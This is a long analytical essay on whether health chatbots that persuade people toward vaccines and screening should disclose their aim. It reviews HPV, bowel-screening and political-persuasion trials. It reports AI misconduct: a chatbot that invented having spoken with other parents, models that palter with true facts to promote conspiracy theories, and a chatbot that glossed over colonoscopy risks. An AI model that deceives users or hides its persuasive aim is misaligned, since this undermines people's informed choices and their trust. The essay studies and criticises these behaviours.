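Research needs can justify withholding an aim for a while, but they do not explain why the screen had to call the AI neutral. The researchers could have left out that word and promised to explain the purpose at the end. A health ministry using the same chatbot with the public would have no experiment to protect, so it would need another reason to withhold its aim.

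### The argument against "sneaky" persuasion

Brown argues that health bodies should not persuade people while appearing to inform them, and calls this "sneaky" persuasion. Brown starts from the point that persuaders select their reasons to produce a particular result. Even if every reason is genuine, the selection distorts the picture of the evidence. Someone who informs also has an aim, which is to give the listener accurate beliefs, but this aim gives them no motive to leave out unwelcome facts.

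Brown draws on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, in which listeners assume that speakers tell them what is relevant. If someone asks whether you are going for a picnic and you reply that it is pouring with rain, they will understand that you are not. People draw conclusions from silence in the same way. Craig did so mistakenly when his doctor said little about the downsides of assistive technologies, and a health message that looks balanced can mislead people in the same way.

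Sneaky persuasion takes advantage of this assumption. Brown compares it to cheating in a cooperative arrangement. Each misleading message benefits from the trust that honest messages have built, but if enough communicators mislead people, people will stop trusting any of them. Health bodies would then find it harder to get cooperation when they need it, for example in an epidemic. Brown admits that this prediction is rather speculative, but the complaint that readers have been misled does not depend on it.

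On this view, a health body may still give advice, because many people want to know what health professionals recommend. Openly persuasive campaigns, such as those that shame drink-drivers, are not sneaky either, because nobody mistakes them for a balanced review of the evidence, though they may be objectionable for other reasons.

The official material in the HPV trial shows that a text can be one-sided without disguising its aim. American parents read a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) titled "Reasons to Get Vaccinated", which makes its aim obvious. The text is fairly one-sided. It reports that certain infections have fallen by 88% among teenage girls and that HPV causes nearly 36,500 cancers a year, but it does not give the risk to any one child or list any side effects. British parents read an NHS page that listed side effects and explained who should not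 have the vaccine. The default chatbot gave more information about side effects than the American page, at least to the parent who asked, but the American page made its aim clearer.

A weakness of Brown's argument is that directional persuasion doesn't always distort the evidence. A deployer that wants parents to vaccinate might give them all the relevant facts and trust these to be convincing. When the evidence for a vaccine is strong, someone trying to persuade may say almost the same things as someone trying to inform, so hiding the aim does less damage to the parent's understanding of the vaccine. In the screening example, the full facts could well lead a user to decline, so a deployer that wants bookings has much more reason to be selective.

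But parents usually can't tell which kind of persuader they are dealing with. They would have to know the evidence already to find out whether a chatbot has left something out. If they knew it was trying to persuade them, they would at least know that they should check.

### Do people already expect health bodies to persuade them?

A health body might reply that nobody is deceived, because everyone knows that its job is to promote health. People expect a used-car salesman to praise the car and say little about its faults, and they may read health messages the same way. Brown accepts that this expectation would make sneaky persuasion less wrong. Readers who had it could be wary and look elsewhere for the other side.

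However, nobody knows how many people read health messages this way, and one possible mistake is worse than the other. A salesman who turns out to be candid does the buyer no harm, but someone who hides a fault when selling a car to a friend betrays them. Brown therefore argues that communicators should assume people expect balance when expectations are unclear. The more a message looks like neutral information, the more people will expect balance.

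The reply is fairly convincing for a page on the CDC's own website, but not for the chatbots in the trial. Parents were taking a survey, where they read on the screen that AI was neutral, and were not knowingly talking to a health ministry.

### Is informing the only proper aim?

Health communication has legitimate purposes besides giving people evidence to weigh. Some people would rather have someone they trust tell them what to do than study the figures. Others have no time to study them, like a user with crushing chest pain who needs to call an ambulance.

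These are good reasons to reject a rule that chatbots may only inform, but they don't justify hiding an aim to persuade. Telling someone to call an ambulance already makes the aim clear. A chatbot can also say, "We recommend this vaccine, and I can explain why if you'd like", which suits both parents who want advice and parents who want evidence.

Brown allows that persuasion may be justified in emergencies, particularly when other people could be seriously harmed. HPV is infectious, so vaccinating one child can protect others later. A health body could appeal to this protection, but the chatbots in the trial rarely did. When a language model rated the conversations for 23 persuasion strategies, arguments about protecting others through widespread vaccination scored close to zero, and they scored zero in the official material. The decision was also not an emergency. Parents had weeks or months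 to make it, and a sentence about the chatbot's aim would have taken a few seconds to read.

Brown also describes a more permissive standard from Oxman and colleagues, who accept persuasion if its advantages outweigh its disadvantages and well-informed people would agree with the justification. Researchers could apply this to the HPV chatbots by showing parents the system prompt afterwards and asking whether they minded. If nearly all said they were glad to have been persuaded, the case for secrecy would be stronger. It would still be unclear, though, why the deployer had not told them at the start.

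### Would telling people make any difference?

Disclosure might have little effect, because many people skip notices and others may not care. The HPV trial cannot settle this, since every parent who talked to a chatbot saw the same introduction. Researchers could have tested it by adding one group of parents who talked to the same default chatbot after reading that its purpose was to encourage HPV vaccination. Given how much parents' answers varied in the trial, about 240 parents in each group, fewer than the trial's own groups had, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12 points to 6.

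If parents who knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them were persuaded just as much as parents who didn't, a deployer could disclose that aim without making the chatbot less persuasive. But the result would also suggest that disclosure does little to protect people from a one-sided message, so it could not replace rules about content.

If the effect fell by half, the result would be harder to interpret. Parents might have been relying on the chatbot's supposed neutrality, in which case concealing the aim to persuade had made it more persuasive. Or the notice might have made them distrust accurate information. Researchers could test what parents knew about the vaccine afterwards. If those who had read the notice knew as much as those who hadn't but were less inclined to vaccinate, they had probably learned the facts and given the chatbot's encouragement less weight, as they were entitled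 to do. If they knew less, the notice may have discouraged them from listening.

The trial provides weak evidence that being open about trying to persuade need not make persuasion less effective. The official material raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating at least as much as the chatbots did, and nearly two thirds of parents were in the United States, where the page's title made its purpose clear. The evidence is weak because the page also differed from the chatbots in content, format and source.

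Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them also matters because it can affect what they reveal. Many parents in the first survey gave considerable weight to their child not being sexually active. They might discuss this freely with a neutral listener, but not with one that will use their answer to argue with them. Leaving out the chatbot's aim is more serious because parents were asked on the screen to "be open and honest". Even if a notice of that aim had changed no one's view of the vaccine, it would have let parents decide how much to tell the chatbot.

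### When the aim is commercial

The HPV chatbots were at least meant to improve children's health. A company that runs a health app also has to make money, and its users may not know how this affects what the app tells them. In *Optimization of What?*, Sax (2021) argues that companies present for-profit health apps as improving users' health, but design them mainly to increase engagement (the time and attention users give the app) and conversion (turning users into sources of profit).

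Sax traces this to the ways apps earn money. Subscriptions, advertisements, extra features and users' data all bring in more when people use the app more often and for longer. Developers can also find out what keeps people using it. When Sax was writing, one of Google's analytics tools could track 500 kinds of event within an app, and developers could change the app's appearance for particular groups of users. Developers can therefore experiment on their users continuously.

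Companies rarely publish the results of such experiments, so Sax looked at job advertisements. Headspace, a meditation app company, describes its mission as improving people's health and happiness. In October 2018 it advertised for an analyst to identify "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". The advertisement is evidence that the company wanted to gain and keep subscribers, which most people already assume about subscription businesses. It does not show that any particular message was manipulative, and an app that people keep using may well be doing them good.

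Sax's concern is that an app needs much the same information to help users as to exploit them, not that it makes a profit. If a chatbot has a record that a user worries about cancer late at night, it can offer either reassurance or a paid scan at that hour. The user cannot easily tell which purpose the chatbot's questions serve.

Stating only that a company is commercial would not help much, because different sources of income create different incentives. A company that earns money from advertising has a reason to prolong the conversation, while one that earns a fee for each test has a reason to end it with a booking. The HPV prompt also instructed the model to keep parents talking over several turns. That seems harmless in a three-minute trial, but the instruction would be worth disclosing if a company earned more the longer people stayed.

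Paid recommendations need the clearest disclosure. Sax describes native advertising, which companies design to resemble the publisher's own content. The chatbot equivalent would be a sponsored suggestion in the same friendly voice as the medical advice. A general notice in the terms of service would hardly help someone reading that suggestion. The chatbot should disclose the payment alongside the suggestion, for example, "This clinic pays us a fee if you book."

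Such offers may become more common. According to Scheffler, the Penn researchers hope to test chatbots that schedule appointments, send reminders and communicate with clinicians. These functions would help parents who want the vaccine but struggle to arrange it. They would also let the deployer act as soon as the chatbot had persuaded a parent, before the parent had much chance to find out who deployed it.

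### Claims that only a person could make

The parents in the trial knew they were talking to an AI, but they could still have been misled by its claim that it had spoken with many other parents. Chatbots talk to huge numbers of people, so a parent could easily suppose that this one was reporting what it had learned from them. The claim gave the model the kind of authority that a nurse gains from years of appointments.

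Other human-like phrases seem less serious. In the same conversation, the model wrote that it was glad to have helped. Few parents would change their view of a vaccine because of that remark, whether or not a language model can be glad. One test is whether the user would give the advice less weight after learning that the phrase was untrue. A claim to have met other parents, treated patients or vaccinated its own children would fail this test, whereas a polite greeting would pass. "I understand" is harder to classify because it may mean only that the model has registered the concern, or it may suggest that the model knows how worry feels.

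The researchers' prompt asked the model to mention that parents had expressed various concerns. The model turned this into a statement about its own conversations, though the researchers never told it to claim any experience. A deployer therefore can't rule out such claims just by checking the instructions it gives the model. The deployer also has to tell the model not to invent experiences and read a good sample of replies, including those with little medical content. An opening such as "Many parents in surveys say they worry about side effects" is true and hardly less effective.

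When Sehgal and colleagues looked for links between the 23 persuasion strategies and parents' final intentions, personal stories had the strongest positive association. This is almost no evidence that stories work, since the chatbots hardly ever told them, and the researchers warn that parents' own attitudes may have shaped the conversations. But a deployer that judges a chatbot only by its results might take the association at face value and ask for more personal stories. The chatbot has none of its own, so it would have to use other people's or make them up.

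A more human manner did not help in this trial, although earlier research had found that informal language can increase trust by making people feel they are dealing with a real person. Parents rated the conversational chatbot as less empathetic than the default one, and the official web page, which was not conversational, persuaded them more.

### What a disclosure should contain

A chatbot should disclose its aim whenever the deployer has decided in advance what users ought to do and users could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a neutral source. This covers the HPV chatbots and the booking reply in the screening example. It does not cover a general chatbot that corrects a false belief because a user has asked about it, and has no further goal. Whatever the law requires, a deployer could meet this standard in a few sentences. For the HPV chatbot, they might read:

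> This chatbot is run by the health ministry. Its purpose is to encourage parents to have their children vaccinated against HPV. It can see the main concern you gave in our survey. It is a computer program and has no experience of other families.

The notice should appear before the parent reveals anything, and the chatbot should give the same answer if the parent later asks about its purpose. The notice also has to describe the deployer's actual aims. If a company keeps whichever version of its chatbot produces the most bookings, bookings are part of its aim, even if the system prompt mentions only helping people.

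Telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does not make up for missing information. Suppose the chatbot in the screening example had said that its purpose was to get people to book the test, and then given the booking reply. The user would have known to be cautious, but they still would not have known about the needless treatment, and someone who has never heard of it is unlikely to ask about it.

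## Should success mean more uptake or better-informed choices?

Many researchers and health services measure success by uptake. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, a proposal to use a chatbot for bowel cancer screening in the Azores, projects thousands of additional completed tests and earlier detection of cancer. Someone who understands the test and declines it counts as a failure by that standard, but as a success if the goal is informed choice.

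### A measure of informed choice

In 2001 the psychologists Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie published a measure of informed choice that combines three things: what a person knows about a test, their attitude towards having it, and whether they have it. Two combinations count as informed:

- The person knows enough, wants the test and has it.
- The person knows enough, does not want the test and does not have it.

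Every other combination counts as uninformed, even when someone knows the facts and wants the test but never gets it.

*Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of a mid-pregnancy ultrasound scan, used an adapted version. Women judged six statements about the scan and needed four correct answers to be classed as having good knowledge. They also rated the scan on four five-point scales, such as one from frightening to not frightening. A total above 14 counted as a positive attitude, and a total below 10 counted as a negative one.

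The invented figures below show how uptake and informed choice can move in opposite directions when a clinic changes what it sends to 100 people.

| Of 100 people | Usual leaflet | Leaflet and pressing reminders | Full counts of benefits and harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, have the test | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Informed, decline the test | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Uninformed, have the test | 35 | 50 | 10 |
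| Uninformed, do not have the test | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Uptake | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Informed choice | 40% | 30% | 70% |

The reminders bring in 15 more people. Ten of them understood the test and did not want it but gave in, so they no longer act on their own attitude. The other five never understood it. With the full counts, more people understand the test but fewer take it, because some who would have gone decide that the benefit is too small for them. Uptake and informed choice can also rise together, for instance if the clinic opens in the evening, when more people who understand and want the test can get there.

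Researchers use the measure widely but also criticize it. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* notes that standards for "good" knowledge vary and that sorting people into two groups may oversimplify their choices. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, add that researchers must first decide what people ought to know. To test knowledge, a Dutch bowel screening study, *Implementation of population screening for colorectal cancer*, planned to use 24 statements, while a German mammography trial, *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, used seven questions, which covered deaths with and without screening and the existence of overtreatment. On a six-question test with a pass mark of four, someone can pass without knowing how many deaths screening prevents or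 that it leads to needless treatment.

The three parts of the measure also leave out how people formed their attitudes. Suppose the user in the screening example reads the family reply, learns all the counts, becomes frightened for the children and books the test. This user knows the facts, wants the test and has it, so the choice counts as informed, even if the fear was out of proportion. The Dutch scan study added a fourth part, deliberation, which would help if the user had booked in a panic. But someone can deliberate at length about the wrong thing. The measure therefore detects ignorance, and pressure to act against one's wishes, better than it detects manipulation that changes those wishes.

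### The bowel cancer screening trial

Some of the researchers who ran the HPV trial in three countries have also tested AI persuasion about cancer screening. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who, as far as they knew, had never been screened for bowel cancer. The two main tests are a stool test, done at home every one to three years, and a colonoscopy, a camera examination done in a hospital or clinic and needed only every ten years if the result is normal.

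The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first read a short story about a cat and a dog in a storm. The second read a page for patients from the medical journal JAMA. The third read a pamphlet that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written for each of them using details such as their age, gender, education and politics. The fourth talked to a chatbot that ran on the same model and had the same details. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Their prompts for both the pamphlet and the chatbot said that the goal was to persuade.

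Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have each test within a year, before and immediately afterwards. The table shows how much more their ratings rose than the ratings of people who read the story.

| Group | Stool test | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert page | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| AI pamphlet | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| AI chatbot | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |

Both AI versions did better than the expert page for the stool test but had no detectable advantage for colonoscopy. People spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the pamphlet, but the chatbot did not do detectably better. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants had a test. They also did not test participants' knowledge, so we can't tell how many of the new intentions were informed.

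Participants rated the importance of 13 possible reasons for hesitating, before and after. None of the three interventions detectably changed any of these ratings compared with the story. If the AI had persuaded people by answering their objections, some of those objections should have mattered less to them afterwards.

The content of the pamphlets supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 rated them for 49 persuasion tactics on a scale from 0 to 3. Social norms averaged 2.06, mainly because of appeals to family responsibility and to setting an example, while facts and information averaged 1.41. One pamphlet, for a 48-year-old man, had a section on conservative values ("faith, family, freedom") and ended by telling him that his community and loved ones were counting on him. It gave no figure for the deaths that screening prevents, but assured him that for most men his age the benefit "overwhelms"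 the risks. The model that wrote the pamphlet had the JAMA page in its prompt, and that page reported only moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit for people aged 45 to 49.

The chatbot relied more on information, teaching in 65% of its turns. It made the person's values explicit in only about 4% of turns, and the average conversation had about eight turns, so it probably never put most participants' values into words. That is a serious omission for a preference-sensitive decision, and a surprising one for a method meant to start from the person's own reasons.

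These findings suggest that encouragement and personal appeals produced much of the increase in intentions, at least in the pamphlets. They do not prove that the AI bypassed anyone's judgement, because the expert page also raised intentions without changing the 13 ratings, and few people would say it bypassed its readers' judgement.

The ratings may also not have captured one good reason for changing one's mind, because they covered screening in general instead of each test. Someone who dreads a colonoscopy may still rate discomfort as important after learning that a stool test avoids it. In the researchers' sample conversation, a participant asked how long an exam takes, and the chatbot explained that a colonoscopy requires sedation, a lift home and a day of preparation, whereas a stool test takes a few minutes. The participant ruled out the colonoscopy and said they would be more likely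 to do the stool test. This was a sensible response to relevant information, and similar responses could explain why the AI had an advantage only for the stool test.

The tactic scores have a different limitation, which is that they describe what the pamphlets contained, and the trial did not test which parts influenced readers. The chatbot, which mostly taught, raised intentions by about as much as the pamphlets did. When participants explained what had convinced them, 34 pamphlet readers mentioned motivation and reassurance, and 17 mentioned accuracy or the quality of the information. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, but some readers evidently thought they had learned something.

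A further trial could settle more of this by comparing the full pamphlet with one without appeals to family or politics, and by testing what readers knew afterwards. It could also ask people beforehand how much they would mind a false alarm or an invasive follow-up. If the full pamphlet raised intentions as much among people who would mind a great deal as among the rest, it would probably be persuading people without much regard to their values.

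Two clinicians each reviewed 50 of the chatbot's messages and judged all 100 accurate and clinically appropriate, so the error rate is very probably below about 3%. But when the participant in the sample conversation said that screening "wouldn't harm me", the chatbot agreed that it likely wouldn't, and never mentioned that a colonoscopy occasionally causes bleeding or an infection. Serious harm is uncommon, so the participant was roughly right, but a chatbot meant to inform them would have explained these risks.

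### Trials that counted vaccinations

Other trials have measured what people did. The largest, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), included 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15, in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of material from Chinese health authorities. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

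After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received a dose, according to vaccination records. The researchers relied on parents' reports of bookings because China has no unified appointment system.

Hou and colleagues measured understanding by asking parents to judge ten statements about HPV and the vaccine, four of which were rumours. The average score rose from 6.3 to 7.1 in the chatbot group and from 6.1 to 6.2 in the other group. This improvement is real but small, less than one extra correct answer per parent on average. The chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine.

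More parents booked the vaccine without becoming more willing to have it, but over 70% were already willing at the start. The chatbot could tell them where to go, what the vaccine cost and whether their daughter was eligible. Of the parents with access to it, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents to act, which would raise both uptake and informed choice on Marteau and colleagues' measure. Parents also chose much of what was discussed, asking a median of 12 questions each, most often about safety and side effects.

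The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the conversations. Coordinators sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and these reminders alone may have prompted some bookings. The researchers also did not combine knowledge, attitude and behaviour to find out how many parents had made an informed choice.

Researchers in Hong Kong have run smaller studies with larger effects. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots among 374 people aged 65 or over. Both showed three-minute videos with the same key facts. One also matched its videos to how ready each person was to be vaccinated, answered questions immediately and helped people plan when and where to go if they were ready. Because the key facts were the same, these additions probably explain the difference in uptake.

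*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot with pre-written replies on South Asian adults. Flu vaccination was far more common in the chatbot group three months later. But the researchers randomised only six community centres, three to each group, so differences between the centres may account for part of the gap. The chatbot had no detectable effect on COVID-19 vaccination, though people's intention to have that vaccine rose at first.

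*Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), describes a flu vaccine chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. The comparison group came from a separate survey, so it may have differed from the chatbot users in other ways.

| Study | Vaccine | Uptake with chatbot | Uptake in comparison group | Did researchers test understanding? |
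|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | HPV | 7.1%, including bookings | 1.8%, including bookings | Yes, with ten statements |
| Wang and colleagues | Pneumococcal | 29.4% | 18.7% | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Flu | 68.0% | 2.0% | No, only intention and hesitancy |
| Wang and colleagues | Flu | 15 of 45 people | 8 of 55 people | No, only intention and attitudes |

Three of the four studies therefore don't show whether the chatbot left people better informed. The older people in Hong Kong may have understood the pneumococcal vaccine well, or simply followed the directions to the nearest hospital. Raising uptake may take little persuasion. In a trial in Argentina that Wong and colleagues describe, the chatbot made it simpler to get a COVID-19 vaccine and did not try to address hesitancy, and uptake more than tripled among some 250,000 participants.

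Researchers sometimes measure how well people think they understand a subject rather than how well they actually understand it. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) reports a trial among 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong. The assistant increased their readiness to have a COVID-19 vaccine and their trust in the government, but had no detectable effect on their overall hesitancy. The researchers also measured "health literacy" by asking people how easy it was to find, understand and judge information about vaccines. Someone who has absorbed a one-sided message may find all of this very easy.

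### The British breast screening leaflet

By 2005, when *How should we measure informed choice?* appeared, UK cancer screening programmes had adopted policies on informed choice, but their leaflets were slower to change. In 2009 critics led by the Danish researcher Peter Gøtzsche complained that the NHS breast screening leaflet did not mention overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. A woman could read the leaflet and agree to be screened without learning about screening's most important harm.

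The dispute led to an independent review under the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, which reported in 2012. The review panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent about 43 deaths from breast cancer and lead to about 129 overdiagnosed cancers. It concluded that screening was worth continuing, but that women needed clear information about both effects.

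The NHS in England published a new breast screening leaflet in 2013 with the subtitle "Helping you decide". It gave both the benefit and the harm per 200 women who have regular screening: about one avoids dying of breast cancer, and about three are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. It also made clear that women could decline. The second figure can only put women off screening, so including it would be a mistake if the goal were uptake, but women need it to make an informed choice.

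The change was incomplete, however. The programme kept an uptake target, with 70% as the acceptable minimum, and still sent many women letters with an appointment already booked. A woman could therefore receive a balanced leaflet along with a default that favoured attending. A chatbot's deployer could easily do the same by putting both figures in the system prompt and then judging the chatbot by the number of bookings.

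### Does uptake matter more because it saves lives?

Public health officials can object that informed choice is the wrong measure of success because the aim is to prevent deaths from diseases such as cancer and infections. The World Health Organization estimates that vaccines prevent 3.5 to 5 million deaths a year. Bowel cancer was expected to kill more than 52,000 Americans in 2025, and nearly a third of Americans aged 50 to 75 are not up to date with screening for it. If success means informed choice, someone who declines the test counts the same as someone who has it, and these deaths are left out of the measure.

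This objection is strongest for vaccines that reduce transmission, because even an informed refusal can affect other people. For bowel cancer screening, the number of deaths is a good reason to offer the test, make it easy to get and recommend it, but it does not show that a person who declines it has chosen wrongly.

Officials can also argue that most refusals rest on false beliefs, so raising uptake mostly means protecting people from their own mistakes. Some evidence supports this. Hou and colleagues cite a survey in a district of Shanghai in which parents who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine scored lower on knowledge. But the survey does not show that ignorance caused their hesitancy, or that most of them would agree to the vaccine if they knew more.

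Many people who go without a vaccine or a test have not refused it. Most of the unvaccinated girls in the Chinese trial had parents who were willing to vaccinate them, but the imported vaccine that parents preferred cost $183 a dose, and the wait for it was often six months or more. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that cost, waiting times and uneven access often affect behaviour more than hesitancy does. In the bowel screening trial, 68% of participants had never discussed screening with a doctor, so some of them may never have decided against it.

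Even if most refusals rested on false beliefs, that would be a poor reason to judge a chatbot by uptake. Correcting those beliefs would raise both uptake and informed choice. The two goals conflict only for people who understand the facts and still decline, and their refusals do not rest on false beliefs.

False beliefs also lead people to accept tests. In the European survey of mammography, 92% of women either greatly overestimated the benefit or did not know it. A deployer that counts only uptake has a reason to correct a user who thinks having no family history means having no risk, but no reason to correct one who thinks screening saves 250 lives in every 1,000. If it corrects only the mistakes that keep people from being screened, it is using the truth selectively, even if each correction is accurate.

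A chatbot can teach people about screening even if its main purpose is to get them tested. *Design and Validation of a Chatbot-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Decision Aid* reports that its chatbot increased women's knowledge and their motivation to have screening, and treats both as good results. Treating higher motivation as a good result is reasonable if it came from what the women learned. To find out, researchers would have to look at the women who learned just as much but became less motivated, and be prepared to count them as successes too.

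## What do experiments on persuasive AI show?

Most trials of health chatbots compare a chatbot with written material or nothing, so they show little about what makes a chatbot persuasive. Studies of political persuasion have varied the model, its instructions and its use of evidence separately, with far more participants. Their results matter for health because a deployer that wants more bookings could use the same methods.

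### Facts persuade more than other tactics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

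A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which shifted them by 6.1 points. The chatbots in the HPV trial had no such advantage over official material, perhaps because parents read about 600 words of that material rather than 200.

The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
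|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (two freely available models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

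The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from the training that developers give a model after its initial training on text. The researchers also trained another model to pick the draft reply that it predicted would change the participant's mind most. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a deployer doesn't need a leading developer's best model to persuade people.

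The instruction to use facts was the most effective of the eight the researchers tried. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen and draw out their experiences, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the experiments, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

That figure is only a correlation, but a later experiment makes it more likely that the claims themselves persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then limited it to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under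 these limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Slower and shorter replies may change a conversation in other ways, but the participant ratings that fell the most were for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were.

These conversations were full of facts, but they typically lasted about 14 minutes, so participants were reading more than two claims a minute. Few people could examine evidence at that speed. Some may have taken the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong, so the persuasion may have been less rational than it looked.

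### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, and in 78% when given other instructions. Choosing the most promising draft reply lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

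The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A participant would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate ones instead of five. This person might both learn more and be misled more often than someone in an average conversation.

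The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become detectably more persuasive. This suggests that a deployer could remove false claims without losing much persuasive effect. But the deployer can't rely on users to notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

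The loss of accuracy may be smaller in health, where many facts are better established than in politics. The clinicians who reviewed samples of replies from the HPV and bowel screening chatbots found no errors, but nobody had trained those chatbots to be as persuasive as possible.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If facts are what persuade people, true beliefs should be easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Their work built on a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

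In the newer experiments, participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a GPT-4o chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows how much their ratings changed.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | Up 13.7 points | Down 12.1 points |
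| Standard | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | Up 4.8 points | Down 11.2 points |

With the first two versions, the model could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. OpenAI's safeguards had no detectable effect on how much it could raise belief. The pattern was similar for theories about health. Among the 101 people in the first experiment who chose a theory about COVID-19, belief rose by about 20 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by about 17 when it argued against it.

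A 12-point shift therefore doesn't indicate whether the new belief is true. It doesn't show manipulation either, since the standard model moved people just as far when it argued against the theories, mostly with accurate claims. If a health ministry reports that its chatbot changed many people's minds, that shows only that the chatbot is persuasive. People's opinions of the chatbot are no better a guide. Participants thought the arguments for the theories were stronger and more informative than those against, and rated the two chatbots as about equally biased.

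The instruction to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by more than half but left the fall almost unchanged. One reason is that the model did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began by arguing for the theory and ended by arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even when the model followed its instructions, it was less persuasive when arguing for the theories than against them.

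The model arguing for the theories still persuaded some people, although its claims were now about as accurate as those of the model arguing against them. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by 8.2 points. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine two true claims to imply a false one.

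The booking reply in the screening example does the same thing when it mentions the deaths that screening prevents but not the needless treatments it causes. An instruction to be accurate would probably restrain a screening chatbot less than it restrained the model promoting conspiracy theories, because someone arguing for a false theory soon runs short of good evidence, while there are true and relevant facts both for and against screening. The deployer would also have to tell the chatbot to include facts on both sides.

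Corrections worked well in these experiments. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction was immediate and came with a warning, and someone who has a misleading conversation at home may not get a prompt correction or a warning.

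GPT-4o is also an old model, and some newer ones are less willing to persuade people. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models refused almost every request to argue for extreme positions, such as promoting radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Such refusals offer little protection in health, because asking a model to encourage someone to have a vaccine or a test is a respectable request.

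### Does personalisation make AI more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing an AI's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and political party. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

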